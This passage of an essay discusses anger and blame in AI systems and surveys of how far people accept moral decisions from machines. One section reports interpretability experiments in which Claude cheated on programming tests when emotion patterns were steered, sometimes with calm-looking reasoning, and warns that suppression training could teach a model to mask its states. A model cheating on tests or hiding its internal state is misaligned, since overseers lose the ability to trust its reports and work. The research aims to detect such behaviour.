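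Designers can keep some of anger's benefits without the urge to retaliate. A system could keep the theft on its list until someone dealt with it, check Colin's excuses against the revision history, and report what it found to the directors. If everyone knew it reported every such theft, that would also deter people. This seems better than adding anger, unless experiments show that anger makes a machine's moral judgements more accurate.

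Removing the anger patterns a model already has is riskier, because the model may rely on them to notice wrongs. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest influencing these patterns earlier by adding more examples of composure under pressure and calm empathy to the text a model learns from. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training as an assistant made intense patterns such as "exasperated" less active and made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active.

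### Training a model to hide emotion

Anthropic's researchers advise against simply training an assistant not to sound angry. They warn that this may leave the internal pattern for anger in place and teach the model to mask it, and that the model could then start concealing things in other situations.

Their experiments show that a model's tone can be a poor guide to its internal state. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Weakening the "calm" pattern made it cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating by about as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

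This makes the advice plausible but doesn't establish it. The researchers changed the patterns directly, rather than training one model to suppress its emotions and comparing it with another. Such training might weaken the patterns themselves, or hide them without making the model deceptive in other ways.

The risk is still a problem for Coeckelbergh's proposal. If developers reward a robot for showing suitable emotions, they may teach it to show those emotions regardless of its internal state. Anthropic's researchers suggest monitoring the patterns themselves and checking the model's work more closely when those for desperation or panic surge. They also want models to openly express the reactions that influence their behaviour. A model could do this without claiming to feel anything, for example by saying that it objects to a request because the request would exploit children.

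### Whether a machine can blame anyone

Suppose an AI tells Colin that he is to blame for what happened to Nadia. *Persuasive blame and third party blame* (Stafford, 2015) describes a theory by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe of how people reach such a conclusion. According to the theory, people notice a bad event, work out who caused it, and consider whether that person acted intentionally and what they were obliged and able to do. An AI could take the same steps using the revision history and Colin's emails.

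Whether the AI then blames Colin, or only reports that he deserves blame, depends on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of blame into cognitive, emotional, conative and functional ones. Chislenko quotes a cognitive theory from Michael Zimmerman, on which blaming someone is judging that there is a "debit" in his moral ledger. He also quotes an emotional theory from R. Jay Wallace, on which blaming someone is having an emotion such as resentment or indignation because of what the person did. An AI could blame Colin in Zimmerman's sense if it can make moral judgements at all. On Wallace's theory, an AI without such emotions could say that Colin is to blame but could not blame him.

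Conative theories define blame by what a person wants or is disposed to do, and functional theories define it by the job it does, such as protesting against a wrong. An AI could meet either definition without resentment if it had suitable goals and acted on them to oppose what Colin did. Chislenko's own view is that people blame by attending to something as a source of badness, which they can do through many kinds of mental reaction. This view also allows for blame without anger.

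The AI doesn't have to be a victim to hold someone to account. A judge can hold a thief to account without having lost anything. A lawyer who writes to Colin for Nadia may feel no resentment but still demands an answer. An AI could play a similar part if Nadia asked it to, or if the company gave it the authority to investigate. Its message would then be more than a report, because Colin would owe somebody a reply.

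The AI could not accept Colin's apology in Nadia's place or forgive him for what he did to her. It would also need to answer for a false accusation. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can serve some of the important functions of blaming people, which gives us some reason to do it. Blaming the AI might help to correct it, but Colin would also need a person to withdraw the accusation and repair the damage.

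### Whether people accept moral decisions from machines

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked North Americans how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make various decisions. The table gives average ratings from separate groups on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
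| whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| the same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| a missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human to the machine even when both made the same decision with the same result. They thought the machines were worse at thinking and almost unable to feel, and these beliefs statistically explained much of their preference. But when the surgery succeeded, the belief about thinking was the only one that clearly helped to explain the preference.

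In another experiment, a medical computer either described itself as emotionless in a flat voice or claimed to have emotions in an expressive one. People rated the expressive version's ability to feel at 1.95, compared with 1.14 for the flat version, but found it hardly more acceptable, at 2.43 compared with 2.29. Bigman and Gray suggest that some people found an emotional machine unsettling, which may have cancelled any benefit. This is a problem for designers who hope to gain people's trust by making machines seem emotional.

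People were more willing to let a machine advise than decide. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and only 4 the computer. But in four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

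People's reasons for accepting or rejecting AI in moral roles vary with the job. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about allocating kidneys. Some participants worried that AI would lack empathy, while others valued its objectivity, and most wanted a human to make the final decision. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found more support for AI when its job was to enforce moral rules that people had already agreed on.

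In their final study, 302 Americans considered a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. They rated, from 0 to 100, whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average was 47 when the job was to enforce existing standards and 34 when it was to decide what the standards should be. In the enforcement group, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of selfish motives, compared with 18% in the other group. So people sometimes count a machine's lack of human desires in its favour, although the average slightly favoured the human even for enforcement.

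People may also be influenced by an AI whose moral authority they reject. Participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) said the AI lacked the empathy and capacity for self-sacrifice that moral judgement requires. Yet discussing dilemmas with it led some to try to reason more like it. One had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI described the situation as ambiguous.

None of these surveys measures how well a machine recognises wrongs, and people's acceptance of a machine can be a poor guide to its competence. When Bigman and Gray told people that the doctor made successful decisions 75% of the time and the computer 95%, 72% chose the computer. But when separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, people did not find either the doctor or the computer significantly more acceptable at 95% than at 75%.
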